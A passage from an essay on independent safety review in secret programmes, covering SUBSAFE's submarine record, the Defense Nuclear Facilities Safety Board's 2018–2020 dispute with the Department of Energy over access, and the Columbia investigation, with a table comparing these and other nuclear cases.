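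From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, in 1968. DVIDS, the US military's news service, reports that the Navy has never lost a submarine with SUBSAFE certification.

The comparison flatters the programme a little. Thirteen of the 16 losses came before 1945, when submarines were cruder and two world wars had put many more of them to sea. Only three came between 1946 and 1963, or one every six years. If that lower rate had continued, the Navy could have expected about 9.2 losses in the 55 years to 2019, and the chance of one or none would have been:

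e^(−9.2) × (1 + 9.2) ≈ 0.001

Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the lower losses, even with the comparison less favourable to SUBSAFE. But better steel, better training or a smaller fleet could also have reduced losses over the same years, and the calculation cannot separate their effects from SUBSAFE's.

Excluding Scorpion from the count of losses is fair when judging the certification, but not when judging the Navy. Five years after Thresher sank, the Navy still had at least one submarine at sea without full certification. Nobody has established why Scorpion sank, so certification might not have saved it. Its case still shows how long it can take to apply a lesson across an existing fleet, even in an organisation that acts on it.

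### An outside board with clearance

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is an outside reviewer of secret work. Congress created it in 1988 to oversee safety at the plants where the US Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear weapons. Under its founding law (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2023), the president appoints five civilian experts in nuclear safety, with Senate approval. They have security clearances and can investigate. They cannot shut a plant, but the energy secretary must say whether the department accepts their recommendations. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, counted ten active defence nuclear sites in 2020, and the Board had resident inspectors at five of them.

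In May 2018 the Department of Energy's Order 140.1 limited the access of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The order excluded plants in the lower hazard categories and those that could not harm "public health and safety". The department defined this as the health of people beyond the site's boundary, which left out workers on the site. The Board objected that the law let it, not the department, decide what fell within its oversight.

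Congress's auditors largely agreed. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that the order contained restrictions on information that were not in the law, and that it broke with long-standing practice. The department had replaced the order that June, after 25 months. According to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020), the new version did not end concerns that the department would hinder the Board. GAO urged the two bodies to agree in writing on how they would work together.

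The Department of Energy's *Desk Reference*, a staff guide to the replacement order, accepts that the Board may obtain the information it considers necessary. But the Board cannot use an information request to make the department write a new document. If nobody at a plant has analysed a hazard, the department has no analysis to hand over, and the Board has to raise the gap in some other way.

The dispute shows the strength and weakness of an outside reviewer with clearance. The department ran the plants, held the records and could use an internal order to limit what the reviewers saw. But the Board had two protections that a reviewer who is there only by invitation lacks: a law it could point to, and a Congress that could send auditors to compare the order with that law.

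### Columbia and an open agency

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank at launch and damaged a wing. NASA staff saw the strike on film during the flight, and engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. The cause was closer to the structural secrecy that Vaughan had found in the Challenger disaster, since no classification rule kept the engineers' worry from the managers.

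The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the organisational causes as much attention as the foam strike. NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem, but the board found that this was not so in practice. Safety staff in the shuttle programme had often accepted serious risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to produce it. The board called this "silent safety" and blamed budget cuts that had left safety teams short of people, independence and authority.

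The shuttle programme could set its own technical requirements and waive them. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board, said in an article by Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, which made it harder for anyone inside the programme to resist schedule pressure.

The board proposed an independent technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's specifications and requirements and over any waivers. It also wanted a separate safety organisation with authority at every level, according to the executive summary published by Spaceflight Now. This division of powers resembles SUBSAFE's. On October 29, 2003, the House Science Committee heard from the Navy while considering what NASA should do. Sullivan described SUBSAFE, and Bowman described the safety culture of the Navy's nuclear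 reactor programme in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*.

The investigators wrote that they had no confidence in the shuttle flying safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone. NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011 and did not lose another crew. That record is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because NASA had lost two shuttles in the previous 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 flights without a loss was about 67%.

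### Secrecy set against independence

The table arranges the cases by how secret the work was and how much power the reviewers had. The ratings are judgements.

| Case | Secrecy | Who lacked the facts | Reviewers' power | Did the lesson reach the next place at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Very high | Plant staff and the Army | Strong once Los Alamos refused responsibility | Yes, before an accident |
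| Windscale | High | The public and other countries | Moderate; mostly the operator's own people | Yes on the site; outsiders waited 30 years for the full report |
| RBMK reactors | High | Plant operators, then foreign experts | Weak | The rule arrived without its reason; the 1983 warning led to no action |
| SUBSAFE | High | The public | Strong, inside the Navy | Yes, but slowly for older submarines |
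| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | High | The Board, in part, from 2018 to 2020 | Wide access in law, but no power to give orders | Depends on the energy department's answer |
| Columbia | Low | Senior managers | Weak | Not after Challenger; NASA made changes after Columbia |

Secrecy did the most harm where it separated the people who understood a danger from those who worked near it, and much less where it only kept information from the public. At Oak Ridge, it became less harmful when an officer let a physicist explain neutrons to plant staff, while the bomb's design stayed secret. The staff needed to know how much uranium solution could safely stand in one tank, which revealed little about how to build a weapon.

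Whether a warning led to a repair depended on whether the people giving it had the power to make others act. The Soviet engineers of 1983 knew about the problem and told the plants, but they could not make anyone act. SUBSAFE's reviewers can withhold approval. Oppenheimer gave Feynman an informal version of the same power, since the Army could hardly go ahead once Los Alamos had refused responsibility.

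These six cases were hand-picked, so they cannot show how much independent review reduces accidents. Chernobyl and Columbia are famous for ending in disaster, and SUBSAFE for its submarines' safety record. Nobody has drawn a representative sample of secret programmes, and any sample would miss those that hid their failures well. The cases also differ in country, funding and technology, any of which might matter more than how the reviewers worked.

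A single case is enough to refute a sweeping claim. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme shows that classified work can have reviewers who are able to stop it, and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows that an open organisation can still fail to act on what its engineers know.

The evidence is stronger within a single case, where readers can follow one piece of information from person to person. The RBMK reactor is the best example, because the IAEA's report includes dated Soviet documents that record rejected proposals. Even there, readers have to imagine what would have happened if the designers had repaired the rods in 1984.

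The American weapons sites might allow a better test. In 2020 half of them had resident inspectors, so researchers could compare how quickly sites with and without inspectors found and repaired faults. The Board probably put inspectors where the danger was greatest, which would make the inspected sites look worse than they are. Comparing the same site before and after an inspector arrived would avoid some of that problem, though the number of known faults might well rise at first.
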